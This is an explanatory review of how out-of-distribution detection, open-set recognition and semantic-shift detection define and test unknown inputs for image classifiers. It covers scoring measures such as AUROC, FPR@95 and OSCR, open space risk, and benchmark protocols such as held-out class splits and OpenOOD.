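# Out-of-distribution detection, open-set recognition and semantic-shift detection: how each defines its unknown inputs

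## Classifiers, unknown inputs and two kinds of shift

Open-set recognition, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and semantic-shift detection are overlapping areas of machine-learning research. All three concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. A classifier in use eventually receives an input that fits none of its categories, and researchers in each area develop and test methods for flagging such inputs. The areas differ mostly in their experiments. Each has its own conventions for where the unknown inputs in a test come from, and these affect what a good result means.

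Most of the work uses images. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie, which it should reject instead of labelling as a dish. The stakes are higher in a self-driving car, where the system should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a kind of object that was absent from its training data. Ordinary classifiers are not designed to do this. Their designers assume that the inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the training data, with the same classes and the same sort of pictures. This is called the closed-world assumption, and data that satisfies it is in-distribution (ID) data.

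### How a classifier turns an image into a class

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and the classes that appear in those examples are its known classes. A neural network gets from a new image to one of these classes in three steps, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set out as a chain of functions. The image enters as a grid of pixel values. Most of the network's layers convert the grid into a list of numbers, the features, and training adjusts these layers until images of different known classes produce different features. A final layer then combines the features into one number per known class. These numbers are the logits, and a high logit counts as evidence for its class. The last step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities. With n known classes and logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability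 of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. For a network trained to classify cars, trucks and buses, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%, so the output is "car".

Now suppose the picture shows a dog. The network still computes features, three logits and three probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest probability still decides the output. The network has no option to answer "none of these". The softmax also discards information that might have helped, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 94% for "car" as 4, 1 and 0, although each is ten points lower.

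Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argue in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that adding a None class for unknown inputs is not workable in practice. Someone would have to decide whether the class covers, for example, all possible images or only natural photographs, collect a finite sample that represents it, and train a much more complex model to capture its variety. The paper also points out that the usual training objective forces a classifier to choose one of the known classes. A network that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class can, in principle, predict no for all of them.

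A deeper difficulty, which Li and colleagues point out, is that training a network only to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If something in a dog happens to match the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may confidently label the dog a truck. The exponential in the softmax makes high confidence more likely still, because it turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an early demonstration in which a classifier of handwritten digits, given random noise, had an average confidence of 91% in its predictions.

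### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade them

Hendrycks and Gimpel nevertheless used the largest softmax probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a detection score, which is a number that the detector computes for each input and compares with a threshold. Softmax confidence is often too high on unknown inputs, but it tends to be lower than on known ones, and a detector needs only that difference. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) states that, for such a score, the detector accepts an input as known if its score is above the threshold and rejects it otherwise. Many other scores now exist, but MSP remains the standard point of comparison, and Li and colleagues describe it as highly competitive.

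No threshold is right for every purpose, because a higher one rejects more unknown inputs but also more known ones. Researchers mostly report two measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose ten known test images receive maximum softmax probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.55, and five unknown images receive the scores in the table.

| Score of the unknown image | Known images with a higher score | Accepted if the threshold is just below 0.55? |
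|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 3 of 10 | yes |
| 0.78 | 8 of 10 | yes |
| 0.60 | 9 of 10 | yes |
| 0.50 | 10 of 10 | no |
| 0.40 | 10 of 10 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Ten known and five unknown images make 50 pairs. The known image scores higher in 3 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 10 = 40 of them, so the AUROC is 80%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A score computed from the network's features reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily.

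FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. In the toy set, accepting nine of the ten known images would reach only 90%, so the threshold has to drop below 0.55 to accept all ten. Three of the five unknown images are then accepted too, which gives an FPR@95 of 60%.

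The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If the weakest known image had scored 0.75 instead of 0.55, the AUROC would rise from 80% to 82%, since only one pair would change order, while the FPR@95 would fall from 60% to 40%. FPR@95 depends heavily on the few known images with the lowest scores, and in a test set this small a single image can determine it.

Papers also differ in which inputs they treat as positive when computing FPR@95, so their figures are not always comparable. The definition above follows Liang and colleagues, who treat known inputs as the positive class. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats the unknowns as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged as unknown when the detector catches 95% of the unknowns. In the toy set, catching all five unknowns means rejecting every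 image that scores 0.96 or less, including seven of the ten known images, so the same detector now has an FPR@95 of 70%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Neither measure reflects how rare unknown inputs are in deployment. A detector that accepts 95% of known inputs rejects about 50 in every 1,000. If only ten unknown inputs arrive with those 1,000, most of the detector's rejections will be false alarms, even if it catches all ten.

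### New classes and new appearances

An input can differ from the training data through semantic shift, a change in what the image depicts, or through covariate shift, a change in how inputs look while their classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose vision system was trained to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift for this system because its class is new, while a car at night is a covariate shift because the class is familiar but the image is darker and has less contrast. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses animals instead. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift for a classifier trained on images of dogs sitting on grass, and a fox is a semantic shift for one trained only on cats and dogs.

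The classifier should reject the bicycle, since every answer it could give is wrong. The car at night is harder to judge because a correct answer exists. *COOkeD* (2025), a detection-method paper, counts such inputs as in-distribution on the ground that the classifier should be able to handle them. Wang and colleagues see a need to detect them too, because the system's performance is likely to get worse after dark. A detection score alone does not settle whether to reject an input, because it is a single number that can be equally low for the bicycle and the car.

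### The grid

Experimenters seldom control lighting or camera directly. They take images from existing datasets, each with its own cameras or websites, rules for selecting pictures, and processing. In practice, then, it matters whether a test image's class is known or new, and whether the image comes from the same source dataset as the training images or a different one. These two distinctions form a two-by-two grid.

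The examples below assume a classifier trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The six are airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer and dogs.

| | Known class | New class |
|---|---|---|
| Same source dataset | a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, kept out of training | a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship |
| Different source dataset | an artistic rendition of a dog | a house number from SVHN, a dataset of street-view digits |

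In all three tasks, the detector should accept inputs from the dog photograph's cell. The unknowns usually come from the ship's cell in open-set recognition and from the house number's cell in OOD detection. Semantic-shift detection covers new classes from either cell, but its tests more often use the ship's cell, where less changes apart from the class.

These conventions have lasted. In their survey, Yang and colleagues described the split between open-set recognition and OOD detection and judged that both tackle the same underlying problem. A later review, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), keeps this split, describing the unknowns in open-set recognition as similar in style to the training data and those in OOD detection as highly diverse. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on open-set recognition, still follows the older pattern. One of its tests uses 100 bird species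 as known classes and draws the unknowns from the remaining species in the same dataset.

Researchers agree least on how to treat known classes in a new style, such as the artistic dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises existing benchmarks for either leaving these inputs out or counting them as unknown. Some newer work focuses on them. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) deals with classifiers that keep adjusting themselves while in use, and assumes a stream of inputs in a new style, some from known classes and some from new ones. The classifier should learn from the known classes, but the new classes can corrupt the learning if it treats them as known.

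The rows of the grid are only a rough guide to appearance. Despite their different names, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 other classes, are both subsets of a larger collection, Tiny Images, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection. Their pictures therefore look much alike, and CIFAR-100 belongs in the top row. Appearance can also change without a new source, as in ImageNet-C, which consists of pictures from ImageNet, a large photographic dataset, with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

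### Every test uses a stand-in

This matters mainly because researchers cannot test a detector on the unknown inputs it will actually meet, since nobody has those inputs in advance. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add that engineers may not even be able to anticipate what they will be. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) states that infinitely many situations could count as unknown, and criticizes testing on other datasets picked arbitrarily. Researchers therefore have to use some set of images to represent all the possible unknown inputs.

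The choice of stand-in can change the result considerably. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the same digit classifier, scored with MSP, reached an AUROC of 85% against letters in printed typefaces, 96% against handwritten characters and 99% against one kind of random noise. Zhang and colleagues also found variation in a larger system, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where MSP averaged an AUROC of 76% on the datasets they group as near OOD and 85% on those they group as far OOD. Near OOD usually means unknowns that closely resemble the known classes, but for ImageNet the benchmark groups datasets by how hard they are for detectors, so some gap is expected. For CIFAR-100, where the groups are based on image content, MSP averaged 80% on near OOD and 78% on far OOD, so a stand-in that looks easy to a person is not always easy for the detector.

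Shafaei and colleagues also pointed out that a detector tuned on one set of unknowns and tested on more of the same may have learned to recognise only that set. They therefore used three datasets, one for the known inputs, one for the unknowns used in tuning, and one for the unknowns used in the test. After running 308 such combinations for each method, they concluded that tests with only two datasets had made detectors look more reliable than they were. However, the third dataset is also a stand-in for the unknowns a detector would meet in use, and it comes from the same stock of existing collections.

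## Open-set recognition: unknowns from held-out classes of the same dataset

In open-set recognition, experimenters usually create unknowns by holding out some of a dataset's classes during training and including them at test time. The task is older than this practice. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of the task, based on a more general concern about how much of the space of possible inputs a classifier assigns to known classes.

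### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues worked with support vector machines (SVMs), a kind of classifier that was common before neural networks became dominant. A linear SVM separates two groups of training examples with a flat boundary. If it learns to tell dogs from birds and frogs, it labels everything on the dog side of the boundary a dog, including points very far from any dog in the training data, so it can easily label a raccoon a dog. The region far from known data is called open space, and a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known class there.

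To measure the problem, let f(x) be 1 at every point x of feature space where the classifier recognises a dog, and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space that it labels "dog", and S a large ball containing both O and the training dogs. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

or, in words, the share of the dog-labelled space that lies far from any known dog. For a linear SVM this is close to 1. If the training data fill a ball of radius r and S has radius R, the risk is roughly 1 − (r/R)^d, where d is the number of features. With only two features and R ten times as large as r, it is already 99%, and one of the paper's experiments used 3,780 features.

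A classifier can bring the risk down to zero by recognising only points very close to its training dogs, but then it misses many real dogs. The definition therefore asks for the function f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_E is the empirical risk, the ordinary error on the training data, and λ sets how much that error counts. Take an invented case with λ = 1, in which the region near the training dogs has an area of 10. A classifier that labels an area of 50 as "dog", including this whole region, makes no training errors but has an open space risk of 40/50, for a total of 0.80. A tighter one labels an area of 10, of which 1 is open space, and misses 5% of the training dogs, for a total of 0.15. An even tighter one labels an area of 4 with no open space in it, misses half the dogs and totals 0.50. The middle one wins.

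The classifier that Scheirer and colleagues built on this idea, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that only the slab between them counts as "dog". As the ball S grows, the slab's share of it approaches zero. They acknowledge that open space risk could be defined in other ways and that the exact quantity may be intractable to compute. Their algorithm minimises a simpler penalty based on the distance between the two boundaries.

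### Training without stand-ins

According to Yang and colleagues, open-set recognition discourages additional training data by design, because researchers want a guaranteed bound on open space risk. This bound does not depend on what the unknowns are. If a classifier recognises dogs only within a limited distance of its training dogs, it will reject anything farther away, whether a raccoon or a bridge, even if it has never seen either.

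Training a classifier on stand-ins for unknown classes does not guarantee that it will limit the region it assigns to known classes. A classifier trained to separate dogs from photographs of bridges learns a boundary between the two, but the region it labels as dog may still be unbounded. Rejecting more bridges at test time is therefore only weak evidence that it would reject raccoons. The bridges also no longer count as unknown, because under the 2013 definition unknown classes appear only in testing.

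Strictly, though, the definition does not forbid using the bridges in training, because it explicitly includes negative training examples from other known classes, and the bridges could be one of these. The ban seems to be more of a convention that grew out of the theory, and some researchers do not follow it. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, distinguish known unknowns, which may be used in training as examples of what to reject, from unknown unknowns, which appear only at test time. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as an extra background class, then tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Most of these characters fell in the background region of feature space, but many overlapped with the digits, and the network gave them a high probability of being a particular digit. One limitation they identify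 is that a background class forces the features of all unknowns into a single region, whatever each unknown resembles.

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) builds the distinction into its tests. In one test, the known classes are ImageNet's 116 dog classes, the classifier may train on 67 classes of other four-legged animals as negatives, and 166 non-animal classes appear only in the test. Across the tests, methods that trained on negatives rejected those classes well but did worse on classes they had never seen. This supports the practical side of the ban, because results on familiar negatives are weak evidence of performance on the rest of open space. It is a weaker argument against using negatives at all, provided that the test includes other classes.

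Much of the field nevertheless follows a stricter rule that allows no extra data for training or for choosing between models. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, call this the controlled setting and compare their results with those of the best methods in it.

### The standard splits

Scheirer and colleagues point out that the experimenter knows the unknown classes in a test but keeps them out of training. They suggested holding out classes to serve as unknowns, but their own object-recognition tests took training images from Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs, and unknowns from ImageNet. Their face tests were closer to later practice, with 12 people from one collection as the known classes and 82 other people from the same collection as impostors.

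*Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) introduced the protocol that most later papers follow. The protocol uses four datasets. MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, which the experimenter divides at random into six known and four unknown. TinyImageNet has 200 classes from ImageNet, with images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and 20 of its classes are known and 180 unknown. The paper's own method generates artificial unknowns from the known classes' images, so it needs no outside data.

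The experimenter trains a network on the training images of the known classes only, then tests it on the test images of all the classes. The experimenter runs this procedure five times, with a new random split and a newly trained network each time, and the paper reports the average AUROC. Two further tests take the known classes from CIFAR-10 and the unknowns from CIFAR-100. Some later work also takes unknowns from outside the training dataset. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) compares methods in both a standard-dataset and a cross-dataset setting.

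Splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes is useful because the two groups of images do not differ systematically in how they were collected or processed. In CIFAR-10, for example, the photographs of ships and dogs have the same resolution, come from the same collection and went through the same processing, so a detector cannot score highly by picking up on a sharper camera or a different kind of file compression. The images still differ in class and in whatever comes with the class, such as background. Ships tend to appear on water and airplanes against the sky, so a detector can reject a ship because of its background.

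### Openness

To describe how open a test is, Scheirer and colleagues proposed a formula that counts classes:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the system has to identify, and the testing classes include both known and unknown ones. Openness is 0% when the numbers of training, target and testing classes are equal, and it approaches 100% as the number of testing classes increases. The square root makes this increase more gradual. In the paper's face experiments, with 12 people in training, the same 12 as targets and 94 in testing, the formula gives 1 − √(24/106), or 52%, which matches the published figure.

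For the CIFAR-10 split, with six training classes, six target classes and ten testing classes, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 13%. For TinyImageNet it is 1 − √(40/220), or about 57%. Neal and colleagues cite the 2013 paper for their definition but give a different formula, 1 − √(K/M), where K is the number of known classes and M is the total number of classes. This formula gives 22.5% and 68.4% for the same splits, so openness figures from different papers may not be comparable.

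A larger problem is that openness depends only on the number of classes. The table lists openness alongside the AUROC that Neal and colleagues measured for the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

| Dataset | Known / unknown classes | Openness (2013 formula) | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 / 4 | 13% | 97.8% |
| SVHN | 6 / 4 | 13% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 13% | 67.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 / 180 | 57% | 57.7% |

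Three of the tests are equally open, yet their results range from nearly perfect to mediocre. Some of the gap comes from the datasets, since photographs of animals are harder to classify than digits. Vaze and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They use the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as the known ones and take unknowns from elsewhere in the full ImageNet database. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Replacing 1,000 unknown classes that are distant in meaning from the known ones with 1,000 closer ones left openness at 18% but lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points.

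Other experiments seem to show that the number of unknown classes greatly affects performance. Oza and Patel (2019), in *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, trained a network on 15 classes of objects and added up to 85 unknown classes to the test, and its performance fell steeply. Part of such a fall can come simply from the larger share of unknown images in the test. Suppose a system classifies every known image correctly and rejects half of the unknown ones. With equally many images per class, its overall accuracy is 100% with no unknown classes, 75% with 15 and 57.5% with 85, even though its ability to separate known from unknown images has not changed. AUROC does not have this problem, because it compares known with unknown images in pairs.

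### Scoring rejection and classification together

Sun and Dong define open-set recognition as identifying unknown-class images and also assigning known-class images to the right class. AUROC measures only the first task. A detector that accepts every dog and rejects every ship has a perfect AUROC even if the classifier labels all the dogs as cats. Neal and colleagues therefore reported classification accuracy on the known classes separately. The two figures still do not show how many known images the system both accepts and classifies correctly at a given threshold.

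The open-set classification rate (OSCR), which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, scores both halves at once. In the notation of Palechor and colleagues, it consists of two rates at each threshold θ:

- The correct classification rate, CCR(θ), is the share of known test images for which the correct class has the highest probability and that probability is above θ.
- The false positive rate, FPR(θ), is the share of unknown test images for which the highest probability of any known class is above θ.

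The OSCR curve plots one rate against the other as θ varies. For example, suppose the classifier is run on the invented test set from the previous section, with ten known and five unknown images, and assigns the wrong class to the two known images with scores of 0.95 and 0.72.

| Threshold θ | Known images accepted and correctly classified | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
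| 0.75 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.85 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.965 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

The AUROC of this set is 80% however many of the ten known images the classifier gets right, but the OSCR curve changes with each mistake. With the threshold at zero, the system accepts every image and the CCR equals ordinary accuracy, here 80%, which is the highest value the curve can reach.

A user who can tolerate a certain share of accepted unknowns can read the matching CCR off the curve. *GHOST* (2025), which proposes a newer rejection method, instead reports the FPR at the point where the CCR is 95% of ordinary accuracy. In the invented set, reaching that point requires keeping all eight correctly classified images, including the one that scored 0.55, and so accepting three of the five unknowns. The paper also reports the CCR by class, since a single threshold can work much worse for some classes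 than for others.

Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it. For a network with 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues report an AUROC of 78.7% on the easier unknowns and an OSCR of 67.0%. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) criticizes this use of the area and names Vaze and colleagues among those who seem to do it. Some methods produce many probabilities so close to 1 that the computer stores them as exactly 1. If some of these belong to unknown images, no threshold separates those images from the most confident known ones, and the curve stops before it reaches low false positive rates. The areas for two methods may then cover different ranges of false positive rates. The missing part is also the most relevant to most applications, which can accept very few false positives.

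### Lucky splits and smaller classifiers

Holding out classes at random makes the test's difficulty depend partly on chance. CIFAR-10 has 210 possible splits into six known and four unknown classes, and the protocol samples five of them. In 112 of the 210, just over half, cats are known and dogs unknown, or the reverse, so the detector has to accept one and reject the other. The same odds apply to automobiles and trucks. If the known classes are airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer and dogs, then trucks, horses and ships all count equally as unknown, even though trucks and horses closely resemble known classes and ships do not.

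For a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, Oza and Patel call similar classes, such as lions and zebras, in-distribution unknown classes, and very different ones, such as bridges and bedrooms, out-of-distribution unknown classes. A random split of CIFAR-10 mixes near and distant classes in uncontrolled proportions, and the average AUROC does not show which kind the detector missed. Palechor and colleagues similarly argue that the small benchmarks do not clearly distinguish degrees of similarity, which makes it impossible to judge in which scenarios a method will work.

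On CIFAR-10, Neal and colleagues measured an AUROC of 67.7% for MSP and 69.9% for their own method, each with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across the five splits. The results therefore varied more between splits than between methods. A small advantage can still be real if both methods ran on the same splits, but a comparison between papers that used different splits would mean little. Vaze and colleagues reused the splits of an earlier paper, perhaps for this reason, which makes their comparison fairer.

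Removing classes also changes the classifier. The TinyImageNet protocol trains on only 20 of the 200 classes, discarding 90% of the training data, though anyone with labels for all 200 would normally use them all. The resulting network has fewer distinctions to learn, so it is less likely to develop features that would set an unknown class apart. On the standard benchmarks, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on the known classes and its AUROC on the unknown ones. Results for a deliberately reduced classifier may therefore be a poor guide to the full one. Vaze and colleagues also doubt that a network can learn what makes something a new class from a few very different classes, such as airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks. Their ImageNet test avoids the reduction by keeping all 1,000 standard classes as known and taking the unknowns from the database's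 other classes.

Pretrained networks also make it harder to say which classes are unknown. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) still use six known and four unknown CIFAR-10 classes, but they train only a final layer, using features from networks that other researchers had already trained on much larger collections. The unknown classes are frogs, horses, ships and trucks. One of the networks, ResNet-50, was trained on ImageNet, which contains pictures of all four, so only the final layer was trained without them.

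That familiarity does not guarantee success. With MSP as the score, ResNet-50's features gave an AUROC of only 60%, while those of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, gave 84%. But it does make the results harder to interpret, since neither figure describes a system that had not seen horses before. Vaze and colleagues had the same problem when they built tests from bird species and car and aircraft models. Pretraining on ImageNet is standard for such images, but its classes overlap with those in the tests, so they pretrained on Places, a dataset of scenes, instead.

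## Out-of-distribution detection: unknowns from a different dataset

In out-of-distribution detection, researchers usually train a classifier on every class of one dataset and take the unknown inputs from other datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced both the term and this test in a paper posted online in 2016. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, he and Gimpel reused existing datasets because earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, and public datasets made detectors easier to evaluate.

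### The first experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether one can predict if a trained classifier will misclassify a test example, and whether one can predict if a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Neither question refers to new classes, and many of their tests had none. The table shows some of their tests, with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score.

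| Classifier and its training data | Out-of-distribution inputs | New classes? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes from SUN, another dataset | yes | 95% |
| Subjects of posts, 15 of the 20 Newsgroups | posts on the other five subjects | yes | 75% |
| Positive or negative film reviews, IMDB | product reviews by customers | no | 95% |
| Positive or negative film reviews, IMDB | snippets from professional film critics | no | 94% |
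| Parts of speech, *Wall Street Journal* | weblogs | no | 61% |
| Speech sounds, TIMIT recordings | TIMIT recordings with airport noise added | no | 99% |

Professional critics' reviews can still be labeled positive or negative, and words in weblogs can still be labeled with the same parts of speech. By the definitions now common in the field, these inputs show covariate shift, and the classifier should try to handle them. The newsgroup test instead holds out classes of a single dataset, as open-set recognition does. It was one of the hardest tests, and only the weblogs, which the paper marks as unusually close to the training data, scored lower.

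MSP beat guessing in every test, but Hendrycks and Gimpel presented it as a baseline to improve on. Liang and colleagues soon did so with ODIN, which also works on an already trained classifier. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax, and slightly alters each input image so that known and unknown images get more distinct scores. In the paper's headline result, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, ODIN cut the share of unknown images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

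### One classifier, many test datasets

Most later work has concentrated on new classes, and the test for images is now fairly standard. In a typical example, Wang and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a common image network, on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then compute a detection score for the CIFAR-10 test images and for images from six other datasets, and report a separate AUROC for each of the six. The MSP figures below are averages over five training runs.

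| Source of unknowns | What the images show | How they differ from CIFAR-10 besides class | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | house numbers | cropped from street-view pictures | 93.7% |
| Textures | surface patterns | often no distinct object | 91.4% |
| LSUN-Crop | indoor and outdoor scenes | small patches cut from large photographs | 95.5% |
| LSUN-Resize | indoor and outdoor scenes | large photographs shrunk to a small size | 94.9% |
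| iSUN | indoor and outdoor scenes | large photographs shrunk to a small size | 94.3% |
| Places365 | indoor and outdoor scenes | large photographs shrunk to a small size | 90.8% |

For classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, unknowns often come from iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), Textures, and OpenImage-O, a selection from the large general collection Open Images.

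The protocol requires that the labels of the two datasets not overlap, as Yang and colleagues stress in their survey. If a supposed unknown from Places365 shows a truck, a detector that accepts it is penalized even though the CIFAR-10 classifier may label it correctly. Comparing class names is not enough to prevent this, and Zhang and colleagues had to remove images of CIFAR classes from two of their test datasets.

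The condition covers only the labels, so the datasets may still differ in their cameras, selection rules and processing, and in whether the pictures centre on one object or show a whole room. A high AUROC means that the detector can tell the two datasets apart, but it does not show which differences the detector relied on. Later experiments suggest that detectors often rely only partly on class.

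### Near and far unknowns in OpenOOD

Almost any dataset with different labels can supply the unknowns, so researchers have chosen very different ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the test setups of more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent pairing of known and unknown datasets. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, specifies which datasets to use and divides the unknowns into a near group and a far group.

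| Known classes | Near OOD | Far OOD | Unknowns for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-1K, or a 200-class subset of it | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | a separate part of OpenImage-O |

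For the two CIFAR datasets, the near group contains pictures of particular objects, such as bottles and apples, while the far group contains digits, patterns and scenes. ImageNet's classes are too varied for its unknowns to be sorted by content, so they are grouped by difficulty. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other classes in the full ImageNet database, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images.

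Every near group includes at least one dataset from the same source as the known images. For example, CIFAR-10's near group includes CIFAR-100, and ImageNet's includes SSB-hard. This gives OpenOOD much of the control over appearance that open-set recognition gets from splitting a dataset, while still letting the classifier train on every class in the known dataset. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of the unknowns in earlier OOD papers would belong in their far group, which may be one reason detectors have improved more slowly on near unknowns.

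The last column of the table covers tuning. Many detectors have settings to choose, such as ODIN's temperature, and Zhang and colleagues report that in several early papers, including the one on ODIN, researchers chose them using test data. OpenOOD instead supplies separate validation images. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images, and the unknown ones come from classes that are not among the test unknowns. Researchers pick the setting with the best AUROC on the validation images and use it for every test dataset.

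Under these rules, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, ODIN had an average AUROC of 83% on near unknowns and 88% on far ones, compared with 88% and 91% for plain MSP. Tuning is probably not the whole explanation, because the networks, unknowns and measure also differ from those behind ODIN's original result. But the reversal suggests that a large gain on one set of unknowns may not carry over to another.

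The validation set is not fully independent either. Its classes are new, but TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O also supply test images, so a detector tuned on one part of a dataset may have an advantage on the rest. Shafaei and colleagues' rule of using three datasets would exclude this overlap. The problem seems to depend on how many parameters are fitted. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) found that choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set did not inflate results, whereas detectors with more fitted parameters mostly learned to recognise particular datasets.

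### Why the protocol spread

The cross-dataset protocol takes little work because nobody has to collect or label new images, and a trained network can be tested on another dataset without retraining. Wang and colleagues used the same network for all six of their OOD tests, so five runs required training five networks. Their four open-set tests each needed a separate network, so five runs required twenty. For ImageNet, researchers can download a trained network, as Zhang and colleagues did when testing detectors that need no retraining.

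Taking unknowns from a different dataset also lets the classifier train on every class, whereas a six-class open-set split of CIFAR-10 discards 20,000 of the 50,000 training images. Keeping every class suits the aim of the field, since Yang and colleagues require that OOD detection not harm classification of the known classes.

The protocol also suits tasks where holding out a class is awkward. In multi-label classification, for example, one photograph can contain a dog, a car and a tree, so removing the class "car" from training means discarding or relabelling many pictures of dogs. Taking unknowns from a separate dataset avoids this. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to systems that predict a number instead of a class. If a system rates how positive a film review is, a sentence unrelated to films is out of distribution.

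Density-based detectors do not need a classifier. They model p(x), how likely an input x is under the training distribution, and flag unlikely inputs, so they can work with unlabelled data. The classifiers described so far instead model p(y|x), the probability of each class y given an input x, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments showed that this is often enough for detection. OpenOOD leaves out density-based methods. According to Zhang and colleagues, these methods usually need specialised networks, have not been shown to work on data as large as ImageNet, and generally perform worse.

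### "A different distribution" is too loose

This breadth makes the task harder to define. OOD detection usually means flagging inputs from a different distribution than the training data, but almost any change to a dataset changes its distribution. For example, a test set of only CIFAR-10's dog images has a different distribution from CIFAR-10, because dogs make up 100% of it instead of 10%, but every image belongs to a known class.

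Yang and colleagues answer that the meaning of "distribution" must fit the application. For most classifiers they take it to mean the distribution of labels, so the rule against overlapping labels excludes the set of dogs. They make exceptions for systems that are not supposed to generalise, such as a game-playing program built for one environment, or some medical classifiers that should accept only images just like their training data. For these systems, any change in the inputs can be a reason to refuse an input.

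Zhang and colleagues found that earlier papers lacked a formal definition and proposed one based on overlap. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its examples (inputs with their labels) fall in a region where the training distribution has essentially none. Photographs of cars meet this condition for a dataset of animals. Taken literally, the definition also covers drawings of dogs if the training data contain only photographs, because the training distribution has no drawings labelled "dog". But elsewhere in the paper they count familiar classes in a new style as in-distribution, so the definition is broader than the task they have in mind.

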